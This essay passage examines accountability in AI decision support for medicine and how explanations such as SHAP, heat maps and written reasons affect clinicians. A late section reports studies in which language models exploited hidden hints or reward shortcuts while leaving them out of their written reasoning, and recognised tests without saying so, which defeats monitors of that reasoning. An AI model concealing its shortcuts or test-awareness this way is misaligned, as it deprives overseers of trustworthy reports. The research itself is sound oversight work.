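There is some evidence that overseers can do better than Green expects. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a technical fault that made Allegheny County's screening tool display wrong scores for some families. It compared the displayed scores with those the model should have produced, and found that call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. But the screeners had the caller's account and the family's records, and they could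 usually decide for themselves. A nurse responding to an alarm may not have that information or freedom to decide.

Another reply is that a person can be involved for reasons other than correcting errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several roles, including giving reasons for a decision and treating those affected with dignity. They argue that lawmakers should say which role they want the person in the loop to fill and then provide for it. For example, a parent may reasonably want to put their case to a caseworker even if the caseworker's judgement is no more accurate than the score. This answers the claim that oversight is pointless, but not the complaint about blame. Someone whose role is to listen and explain should not be liable for failing to detect a faulty model.

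The AI Act places its oversight duties on organisations. The provider must make oversight possible, and the deployer must assign it to people with the necessary competence and authority. This addresses part of Elish's objection, but it helps a nurse only if authorities enforce those duties, which will not apply to most systems until 2027 or 2028.

Green would go further and require an agency, before it adopts a tool, to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would also have a chance to reject the plan. This process would be slow, and small agencies may not be able to run the studies. For decisions such as removing a child or detaining a defendant, though, it's hard to see why an agency should rely on untested oversight.

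### Conditions for real responsibility

A person can fairly answer for a decision if they had a real chance to make a different one and could have known that they should. In decision support, this requires several things at once:

- **Information.** The person knows what the model predicts, which facts it used, which were missing and how often it is wrong for such cases. They also have some evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as the patient in front of them.
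- **Time.** The workload leaves enough minutes to look at that information before acting.
- **Authority.** The person can depart from the advice without needing permission that rarely comes, and managers don't punish reasonable departures that turn out badly.
- **Competence.** The person has the training to judge the case and still gets enough practice at doing so without the model.

A shortfall in one condition limits the benefit of the others. Suppose a model gives wrong advice in 100 cases. If staff have time to examine 60 of them, can recognise the error in half of those, and are able to act on it in 80% of the cases they recognise, they correct 24:

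$$100 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 24$$

If better explanations raised the share of recognised errors from 50% to 80%, the total would be about 38. But if staff had time to examine only 10 cases, they could correct at most 8, even if they recognised every error. A hospital in that position should spend on more staff or on reducing alerts before it buys better explanations.

Even when all four conditions hold, the nurse can answer only for the response to an alert. The developer chose transfers as the label and should answer for that. The hospital set the threshold and the staffing, and it decided to use the model, perhaps without any evidence that calling a doctor helps the flagged patients. A written agreement made before the system goes live can assign each of these choices to a named person, who then has a reason to ask for the evidence behind it.

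If the hospital can't meet the conditions, it should treat the alert as an automated rule that staff carry out. The nurse would then answer for following the procedure, as a pilot does with a collision warning, and the people who approved the rule would answer for whether the rule was good.

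## Deciding what an explanation is needed for

A nurse who is accountable for the response to an alert needs information about the model, and the usual proposal is to attach an explanation. An explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced an output or how the model works in general. It might be a list of the facts that raised a patient's score, a heat map that highlights part of an X-ray, or the full formula of a simple model. Explanations take time to produce and read, so whoever specifies the system has to decide what the explanation should improve.

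### The argument from mismatch to explanation

It takes several steps to get from Lipton's thesis about why people ask for explanations to the claim that they need them:

1. Training minimises average error on a recorded label, and the test score usually measures the same kind of error.
2. The people who use the model, or live with its results, also need things that this error leaves out.
3. Developers cannot write all of those things into the objective or test for them directly.
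4. Information about how the model reaches its outputs can show where they are missing.
5. Somebody who receives that information can recognise the problem and act on it.
6. That person therefore needs an explanation.

The care programme, the pneumonia project and the ward alert all support the claims about training and human needs, but the rest of the argument is less certain.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish uncertainty from incompleteness to defend the claim that developers cannot write everything down. People can quantify uncertainty and reason about it, as with the possible error in an estimate of a missile's position. If the ward model was trained on few patients over 90, the hospital can estimate how unreliable its predictions are for them and allow for that. Incompleteness is a gap in the statement of the problem, and it produces a bias that nobody has quantified. If the label partly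 records how many beds were free, a margin of error calculated from the same records will not include the resulting bias.

Incompleteness has several sources. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender may want fair decisions without being able to define fairness fully. Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that nobody has worked out in advance.

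Some of these gaps can be closed without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that researchers on fairness and privacy defined some of their aims exactly, and then made rapid progress without needing interpretable models. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the care programme's label by comparing scores with health records, without having to explain any of the scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim also call explanations one of several ways to make such gaps visible. The argument therefore gives a reason to consider an explanation, but a better label or a direct test may be enough.

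They also say that explanation is unnecessary if unacceptable results would have no significant consequences. It is also unnecessary if people have studied the problem well enough, and tested the system thoroughly enough in real use, to trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Their examples include sorting post by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. The tests must also cover the decision that people will base on the system, which the accuracy tests of the pneumonia models did not.

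Lipton reaches the same conclusion without assuming that anything is wrong with the label. A developer may train a model to reduce error even though its purpose is to give information to a person. Lipton compares this to a PhD student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. The adviser could simply name a conference, and the choice might be good, but the student couldn't combine the adviser's knowledge with their own. An explanation can help even if it reveals nothing about the model's inner workings. For instance, a diagnostic model could show the doctor similar past cases.

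Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the COMPAS score, which is used in courts, does not depend on how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to combine the two by hand. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes the seriousness of the crime will give the crime too little weight. To avoid this mistake, the judge needs to know one fact about the model, which is the same for every defendant.

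### What an explanation adds for an ideal reasoner

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) test the argument with decision theory. They treat an explanation as a signal and ask how much it could improve someone's decisions.

They start with an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each signal occurs with each true state of the world, updates beliefs by the rules of probability, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. If $V$ is the signal, $s$ the true state and $a$ the action, the reasoner's expected score is

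$$R_V = E_v\Big[\max_a E\big[u(a,s) \mid V=v\big]\Big]$$

Without any signal, the reasoner has to choose the same action every time, and the best possible score is $R_\varnothing = \max_a E[u(a,s)]$. The value of information is the difference:

$$\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$$

Guo and colleagues' main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one scores a fixed $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, because nobody then learns whether the patient had the disease. A biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above $\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ is a threshold like those in the earlier sections. They set it to 0.5.

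Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. A biopsy for everyone scores 0.40 on average and a biopsy for nobody scores 0.50, so $R_\varnothing$ is 0.50. Suppose also that a scan shows a shadow in 50 of the patients. Of these, 35 have the disease, as do 5 of the other 50. The ideal reasoner orders a biopsy for everyone with a shadow, which scores 35 points, and for nobody else, which scores another 25. The average is 0.60, so the scan is worth 0.10.

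A model that reads the scan now predicts a 70% risk for the patients with a shadow, and a heat map highlights the shadow. The ideal reasoner still scores 0.60, because both the prediction and the heat map come from a scan that the reasoner has already seen. Guo and colleagues prove that this is always so. If $X$ is the set of facts the reasoner has, including the model's inputs, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, and $Z$ an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction, then

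$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The proof uses David Blackwell's theorem that a signal is worth at least as much in every decision as any other signal you can produce from it without knowing more about the true state. Someone who has the facts and the prediction can compute the explanation, so adding it cannot raise the value of what they have. It cannot lower the value either, because they can ignore it. Given the facts and the prediction, the probability of an explanation is the same whatever the true state, $p(z \mid x, \hat{y}, s) = p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$, so seeing it does not change the reasoner's beliefs about the patient.

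This may look like a strong argument against explanations, but the same reasoning gives a second result. If the reasoner has all of the model's inputs, the prediction adds nothing either:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y}} = R_X$$

Most people would accept that a model that reads images well can be useful to a radiologist, even though the radiologist already has the whole image. People need predictions because they cannot extract everything from the inputs themselves, and an explanation can help for the same reason. The proposition does rule out the common argument that explanations must be useful because they contain information, so anyone who expects an explanation to help has to say what the user would miss without it.

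### Three measures of an explanation's value

Real users fall short of the ideal reasoner, and Guo and colleagues propose three measures of how much an explanation could help them and how much it does. Suppose the doctor in the example orders a biopsy only when the prediction is high and the doctor can see the shadow. Without the heat map, the doctor orders a biopsy for 30 of the 50 patients with a shadow, and the heat map raises this to 40. The disease rate is 70% in each group.

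| | Biopsies | Biopsies that find the disease | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doctor with scan and prediction | 30 | 21 | 0.56 |
| Doctor with scan, prediction and heat map | 40 | 28 | 0.58 |
| Ideal reasoner with scan | 50 | 35 | 0.60 |

- **Theoretic value** is the ideal reasoner's score with the facts minus the score with no information, $R_X - R_\varnothing$. Here it is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. It is the same for every explanation, because it measures how much there is to gain from telling patients apart.
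- **Human-complementary value** is the part of that gain which people's own decisions do not already capture, $R_X - R_{A^H}$, where $A^H$ stands for the decisions they make without the explanation. Here it is 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04.
- **Behavioural value** is the change in people's average score when they get the explanation. Here it is 0.58 − 0.56 = 0.02, half of what was possible. It can be negative, and measuring it properly requires giving the explanation to people at random.

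Guo and colleagues apply the first two measures to hospital records and chest X-rays. They have to group similar images first, because every X-ray is unique and an ideal reasoner could otherwise memorise the outcomes. The theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score with no information, so an explanation could help improve decisions.

They then compare four explanations. Two, LIME and SHAP, score how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. The third shows the most similar past patient with the same predicted label, and the fourth shows the most similar one with the opposite label. The past patients were more informative than the scores, but each explanation alone was much less informative than the X-ray, so a doctor would still have to look at the image.

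The human-complementary value is also about 0.12, so the simulated doctors' decisions captured almost none of the available gain. Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports. The "disease" was heart dysfunction, which they inferred from blood tests and which doctors do not usually diagnose by biopsy. The example shows how to calculate the measures but is poor evidence about actual doctors.

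Their analysis of two earlier experiments with real people is more informative. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did little better than chance without help, so they had much room to improve. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, which suggests that much of the gain had little to do with how the model worked. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using in their own decisions, and four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

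Guo and colleagues therefore recommend testing a few people without an explanation before designing one. For the ward alert, the hospital could ask nurses to assess past cases using only the record and the score. If they already catch nearly everything the record shows, even a perfect explanation will not improve those decisions.

### What the proposition leaves open

Guo and colleagues describe several ways in which people differ from an ideal reasoner, who has unlimited time and already knows how every fact relates to the outcome. Some people perceive the facts imperfectly, like the doctor who misses a faint shadow, and an explanation can direct their attention to what they missed. Others have sound beliefs but act on them inconsistently. They may choose better if the explanation helps them judge whether a particular prediction is right, for instance by comparing the facts it highlights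 with what they know about the disease.

Most explanations don't help a user who doesn't know how either the facts or the predictions relate to the outcome. For example, a list of important words is useless to someone who can't tell which words should matter. This user needs more direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

The proposition also assumes that the user has the model's inputs. If the ward nurse has not opened the record since noon, "Blood pressure has fallen since 2 pm" is new information, though a plain display of recent readings might work as well.

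This argument's most important assumption is that somebody has already defined the true state and the utilities correctly. An evaluator who uses transfers to intensive care as the true state will credit an explanation only for helping nurses predict transfers. If the explanation leads someone to realise that transfers are the wrong label, the calculation does not include that benefit.

Auditing changes the decision, and therefore what counts as information. Suppose two models both give a pneumonia patient a 5% risk of death, one because the patient's oxygen level is normal and the other because the patient has asthma. An auditor who has the patient's record and the 5% estimate cannot tell which model produced the estimate, but an explanation could show which one did. The proof does not apply here because the unknown is the model itself, and the explanation depends on the model.

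Guo and colleagues include a small experiment of this kind. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones, then asked an auditor, also a language model, which of the two had produced a given text. The explanation described up to five patterns in the model's internal activity. Three patterns were enough to give an ideal reasoner nearly all the available information, but the auditor's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three patterns and 4 with five. The explanations contained far more information than this auditor used, though people might do better or worse than it did.

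### Explaining a case and auditing a model

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish explanations of one decision, such as why a lender rejected an application, from explanations of the general patterns a model has learned. They suggest that justifying a decision requires the first kind and looking for bias requires the second. The time available may also differ greatly, from seconds for a nurse to days for an auditor.

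*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction by comparing models with laboratory tests. Doctors know which chemical reactions a blood test depends on, and they accept the test even though they can't explain why one patient's sample gave a particular value. Amann and colleagues think a general account of a model may be enough for some uses, but that riskier uses need an explanation of each prediction so that doctors can spot a patient unlike those in the training data.

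They also describe a problem that developers, not doctors, needed to find. A model at Mount Sinai hospital in New York was good at identifying high-risk patients from X-rays there, but did badly elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for patients in intensive care. Testing at another hospital revealed that something was wrong, but an explanation that pointed to traces of the machine could have shown the developers the cause and warned them before they tested the model on patients. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 review of the field, cites a survey which found that organisations often keep explanations for internal troubleshooting like this and do not show them to users.

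Sometimes both developers and users need to know what the label means. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among models that predict it. Most claimed to follow the same international definition, but many ignored urine output, its strongest predictor of how patients will fare. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured, estimated or ideal weight. A doctor who reads "high risk of kidney injury" cannot know what to do without knowing which condition the model predicts, and a list of influential inputs would not supply that information.

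The following table sets out what could reveal each kind of mismatch on the ward, and who could use the information.

| Where the objective and the goal part | What could reveal it | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The label | A definition of the label, and a comparison with reviewed charts for each group of patients | The developer, the buyer and outside auditors, with help from staff who know how the records arise |
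| The weighing of errors | The ratio of harms behind the threshold, and counts of missed emergencies and false alerts | The managers who set the threshold, and the staff and patients whose values it should reflect |
| The effect of acting | How past patients were treated, the estimated risk under each action, and general patterns that doctors find implausible | Researchers, senior clinicians and regulators, and the nurse in a short summary |
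| The person who receives the advice | The readings behind this alert, their age and any gaps, and records of what staff did after earlier alerts | The nurse at the bedside, and managers who review the system |

Explaining each prediction is most useful to the bedside nurse, who must compare the alert with other evidence about one patient. It is of little use for finding a bad label. If a model that predicts spending gives a patient a low score because they seldom visit a doctor, an accurate explanation will list few visits and few prescriptions, which look like ordinary signs of good health. The fault appears only when somebody compares the scores of many such patients with their actual illnesses.

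A single case also doesn't show how errors are weighed. An explanation of why a patient scored 12% doesn't help anyone decide whether the threshold should be 10% or 20%. A general view of the model can help doctors understand the effect of acting, as the readable rule about asthma did, but only if they recognise that a pattern results from treatment.

McCradden (2021), in *When is accuracy off-target?*, recommends telling clinicians exactly which part of the decision a model covers. The letter discusses a simulated system that recommended antidepressants based on the risk that patients would stop taking them. A doctor must also consider symptoms, side effects, cost and the patient's wishes. McCradden suggests that explanations citing facts about the patient may make it seem that such a system has weighed all of these. A short label such as "risk of stopping treatment only" corrects that impression.

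### Whether to require explanations

The disagreement about medical AI is mostly over whether a doctor may rely on a model that nobody can explain. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes two positions. On the Validation View, a doctor may rely on the model if it has passed tests like those for drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor must also have an explanation of why the model produced the output.

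The philosopher Alex London is a leading defender of accuracy over explanation. As Pierce and colleagues summarise his argument, doctors often cannot explain why their treatments work, so it is unreasonable to demand more of a model. Doctors used aspirin long before they understood how it worked, and citrus fruit saved sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why. A plausible explanation can also do harm. Doctors used to give dopamine to prevent kidney injury because it increases urine production, until trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

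London wants regulators to limit each model to tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable. This restriction would work well in the pneumonia case. It would have stopped hospitals from using the model to send patients home, because nobody had shown that it was reliable for that task.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also put validation first. They review ways current explanations can mislead people about individual patients, and advise against requiring clinical models to be explainable. Holm describes one of these problems, the interpretability gap. A heat map shows which area of an X-ray was important, but not what about it mattered. The doctor has to infer that, and will tend to assume the model responded to whatever the doctor finds suspicious.

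A model that learned the wrong label will pass validation if the test uses the same label. Pierce and colleagues add that good accuracy over a whole group does not help a doctor notice when the model is wrong about an unusual patient. They conclude that accuracy is enough to justify most decisions for today's patient, but that doctors need to understand causes to treat future patients better. That need is a reason for medical research more than for explaining models, because, as Rudin points out, an explanation of how a model works is different from an explanation of how the world works.

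Rudin wants developers to build models that people can read directly, instead of opaque models or explanations added afterwards. An added explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, users cannot tell whether they are looking at one of the other 10%. Even an explanation that reproduces the predictions may give the wrong reasons. For example, a model that uses age and criminal record can look as if it uses race, because race is correlated with both.

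Rudin also argues that readable models are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. One such model uses only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. The three rules are also much easier to check than a form with 130 entries. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of such forms will contain at least one mistake.

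Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require the organisation to report how accurate a readable model is. This seems hard to object to, since it helps a buyer judge the trade-off. The stronger rule depends on how often readable models are as accurate as opaque ones. Amann and colleagues reply that traditional readable methods still perform worse than neural networks for many uses, and Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Readable models also take more expertise to build. The three rules still predict arrests, which are a doubtful proxy for crime, and being able to read the rules makes that problem easier to notice but does not correct it.

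Maya Krishnan argued against interpretability as a general requirement by examining the problems it is supposed to solve. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) lists three of these problems: doctors may not be justified in accepting advice they do not understand, they may be unable to detect discrimination, and they may have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with the model.

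Only some of these problems need an explanation. Evidence that a model is reliable can justify accepting its advice, as it does for a blood test. Comparing results between groups can reveal discrimination, as it did in the care programme. Disagreement is harder to settle without information about the case. If the model predicts a low risk and the doctor is worried, the doctor needs to know whether the model had the test result that caused the worry. A list of the model's inputs may be enough to show this, but if the model did have the result, the doctor will want to know why it made so little difference.

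Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the fact for models that people cannot read. They agree that these explanations only approximate the model, but argue that the reasons human experts give also only approximate how they reached their judgements, and that scientists often learn from simplified models. An approximation can be useful if it helps a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs. They do not claim that explanations solve every problem with opaque models, and would combine them with information about reliability, training data and known weak points, and with what Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call institutional explanations. These explain, for example, who built the system, what they did to avoid bias, and how they worked with its intended users.

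Holm defends explanation on the narrower ground that patients should share in decisions about their care. In Holm's example, taken from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the model is very accurate, but not why this treatment is better for her than the alternatives. Holm finds that insufficient for a decision the patient is supposed to make with the doctor, though it may be enough for other decisions. The example is persuasive that she needs reasons, but it is less clear that an explanation of the model would supply them. She probably needs the expected results of each treatment and the evidence behind them, which a list of influential inputs does not provide.

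These positions disagree less than they seem to, because some concern different uses. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed the arguments and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act by themselves, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when a system helps to allocate scarce medical resources. Someone refused a place in a care programme may be owed reasons even if those reasons would not have changed the decision. Guo and colleagues' proposed measures would miss this benefit unless whoever set the utilities counted fair treatment as part of the outcome.

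## Choosing an explanation and testing it on its users

Suppose the hospital finds that its nurses sometimes dismiss alerts that the patient's record justified, and decides to add an explanation. It can choose from several kinds, which explain different things about the model.

| Kind | Question it answers | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | How does the model treat every patient? | A card listing the points that each reading adds to the score |
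| Feature attribution | How far did each fact move this score from the average? | "Blood pressure +30, heart rate +20" |
| Heat map | Which parts of an image affected the output? | Colours over a chest X-ray |
| Similar cases | Which past patients had similar data? | Three earlier patients and what happened to them |
| Counterfactual | What change in the facts would have changed the output? | "No alert if blood pressure had been 105" |
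| Written reasons | What case can a language model make for the output? | A paragraph about falling blood pressure and a possible infection |

### How the main kinds work

A readable model, such as the pneumonia model made of curves or Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, is its own explanation. The other kinds of explanation give only a partial view of a hidden model.

A **feature attribution** divides a prediction among the facts behind it. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a game's winnings among its players. Suppose the ward model predicts 10% on average and 60% for a patient with low blood pressure and a fast heart rate.

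| Facts given to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Blood pressure only | 30% |
| Heart rate only | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

Adding blood pressure first raises the prediction by 20 points, and adding it after heart rate raises it by 40. Its Shapley value is the average, 30 points. Heart rate adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values sum to 50, which is the gap between this patient and the average. With a set $N$ of $n$ facts, the value of fact $i$ is

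$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the prediction when the model has only the facts in $S$. Most models can't run with a fact missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. The answer therefore depends on who those patients are. The nurse also can't see from "+30, +20" that 20 of the 50 points arise only because the two facts occur together.

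**Heat maps** do a similar job for images. They are popular in dermatology: *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on explainable tools for skin cancer. The most common technique was Grad-CAM. An image network computes many maps $A^k$, each of which records how strongly some visual pattern appears in each cell of a coarse grid. Grad-CAM measures how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if a map became slightly stronger. It uses the average of this over the grid as a weight $\alpha_k$, and colours each cell by

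$$\max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested a chest X-ray system whose grid was 7 by 7. On an X-ray 35 cm across, each cell would cover 5 cm by 5 cm, which is fine enough to point to part of a lung but not to a small nodule. Other methods give finer maps, but *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, warns that these are often noisy and can change a lot after a tiny change to the image.

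The software finds **similar cases** by turning each case into a list of numbers and looking for past cases with the closest lists. Showing only cases that match the model's prediction can make its advice look better supported than it is. Suppose six of the ten photographs most like a patient's mole show harmless moles and four show melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If the model predicts melanoma and the system retrieves only cases with that label, the user won't see any of the six harmless moles.

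A **counterfactual** is the smallest change to the facts that would alter the output. For a patient with facts $x$ and a threshold $p^*$, the software searches for the closest $x'$ that falls on the other side:

$$\min_{x'} \; \text{distance}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < p^*$$

There are often several such changes, and the software may pick one that nobody could make, such as becoming younger. A counterfactual also describes the model rather than the patient, so "No alert if blood pressure had been 105" does not mean that a drug that raises the reading to 105 would remove the danger.

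### Limits of attributions and heat maps

Even a correctly calculated attribution may not show what would happen if the fact changed, though people often read it that way. Suppose patients are split equally among three heart rates, and two models use heart rate alone.

| Heart rate | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5% | 45% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 130 | 45% | 5% |
| Average | 30% | 30% |

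For a patient with a heart rate of 100, both models predict 40%, and heart rate has a Shapley value of +10 points in both. If the rate fell to 70, Model 1's prediction would drop to 5% and Model 2's would rise to 45%. The nurse sees the same explanation from both models and cannot tell from it which way the prediction would move.

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the problem is general. Their result covers methods, such as SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and whose attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. For families of models as flexible as neural networks, these methods can fail to beat random guessing at questions such as whether raising an input value would raise the prediction. The theorem shows only that such failures are possible,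 so attributions may still be informative for a nearly linear model. A simpler way to find out what a change would do, which the researchers also recommend, is to run the model again with the changed value.

Finding an unsuspected fault is harder still. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained image models to depend on cues planted in the pictures, then tested whether explanations would expose that dependence. They tried attributions, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the most influential training images. None was effective when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, like a blurred background. A blur covers the whole background, so a heat map has no single spot to mark. Some attributions also pointed to a cue that the model did not use.

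The model that had learned to recognise one hospital's X-ray machine was an easier case, because the machine left visible traces in specific places in the images. An auditor who finds nothing odd in a few hundred heat maps has weak evidence that the model is sound. Testing the model on images from another hospital, or on images with a suspected cue removed, gives stronger evidence.

### Written reasons and what produced the output

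An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A language model can write fluent reasons that are not faithful, and how likely this is depends partly on how the system works. In some systems, one network makes a diagnosis and a separate language model then writes a case for it. The language model has no access to the first network's workings, so its text can be medically sound without explaining why the network gave that diagnosis. In other systems, one language model produces both the diagnosis and the reasons, so the reasons could have influenced the diagnosis.

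Even then, the text can leave out the deciding factor. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained language models on questions with misleading hints, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and rewarded the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Afterwards, 88% of responses exploited the hint without mentioning it, compared with 6% when the researchers had first taught the model to acknowledge the influence of hints. Models taught this way still used the hints, but mentioned them up to 94% of the time, so a reader could notice.

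Training can also make reasoning less informative by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the grading put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. During training, signs of shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) became 26% more common in the solutions, while words about them became 61% less common in the reasoning. A person who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level.

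Nobody ran this experiment on medical advice, but a developer could easily create the same conditions by having doctors rate a model's explanations and training the model to produce the ones they like. Reasons that would have worried a doctor may then disappear from the explanations while the underlying fault remains.

Researchers at Anthropic compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activity, using a tool that translates that activity into English. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the translations showed signs that the model had recognised a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of them, the written reasoning almost never mentioned recognising a test. The translations are only approximate.

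How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on the reader. A doctor who reads "the left lung shows fluid" can check the left lung, and the sentence is useful if it is true, whatever led the model to its answer. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses age or the brand of scanner needs a faithful account of how it reached its answer, and should not rely on written reasons for that.

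### Experiments with wrong advice

The meta-analysis described earlier found no significant average effect from adding explanations, but averaging over right and wrong advice can hide large effects in opposite directions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the clearest test of whether explanations expose a faulty model, an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants cases of patients with respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A random half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the model's advice.

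Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models. One gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heat maps did not reverse this loss, even though they showed the actual fault and doctors know that pneumonia affects the lungs, not the bones. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand what a heat map is meant to communicate as well as what it shows.

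Explanations in words did no better in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), in which 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored each drug as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 without advice. A third of the simulated recommendations were wrong.

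| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty (a note that the advice used diagnosis codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules for prescribing | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation, but they averaged 0.356 with advice, the same as without it. Only wrong advice accompanied by facts from the patient's history led to a score significantly below the baseline, at 0.262. True facts about the patient may have made a bad choice look carefully considered. But the margins of error for the four kinds overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that those facts were worse than no explanation.

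Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied a decision with no agreed right answer. Eighty-six intensive care doctors each prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI system's recommended dose shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour. The shift was 85 ml an hour when the dose came with a list of the facts that most influenced the recommendation, so the list had no detectable added effect. Some doctors remarked that the facts on it made no physiological sense. The experiment did not measure whether the changed prescriptions would have been better for the patients.

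Kayser and colleagues assessed the quality of the explanations separately from that of the advice. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with advice that was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, since an explanation can describe an image accurately even when the diagnosis is wrong.

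| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation mostly correct** | Users tend to agree, rightly | Users tend to agree, wrongly |
| **Explanation mostly incorrect** | Users tend to doubt good advice | Users tend to notice the mistake |

Making explanations more accurate without improving the diagnoses moves cases from the bottom row to the top, which helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong. Text explanations led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful option tested.

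### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared four kinds of advice from an AI system in two groups of people. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the full design. In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The system was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or written reasons.

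Advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The change depended on whether the advice was right:

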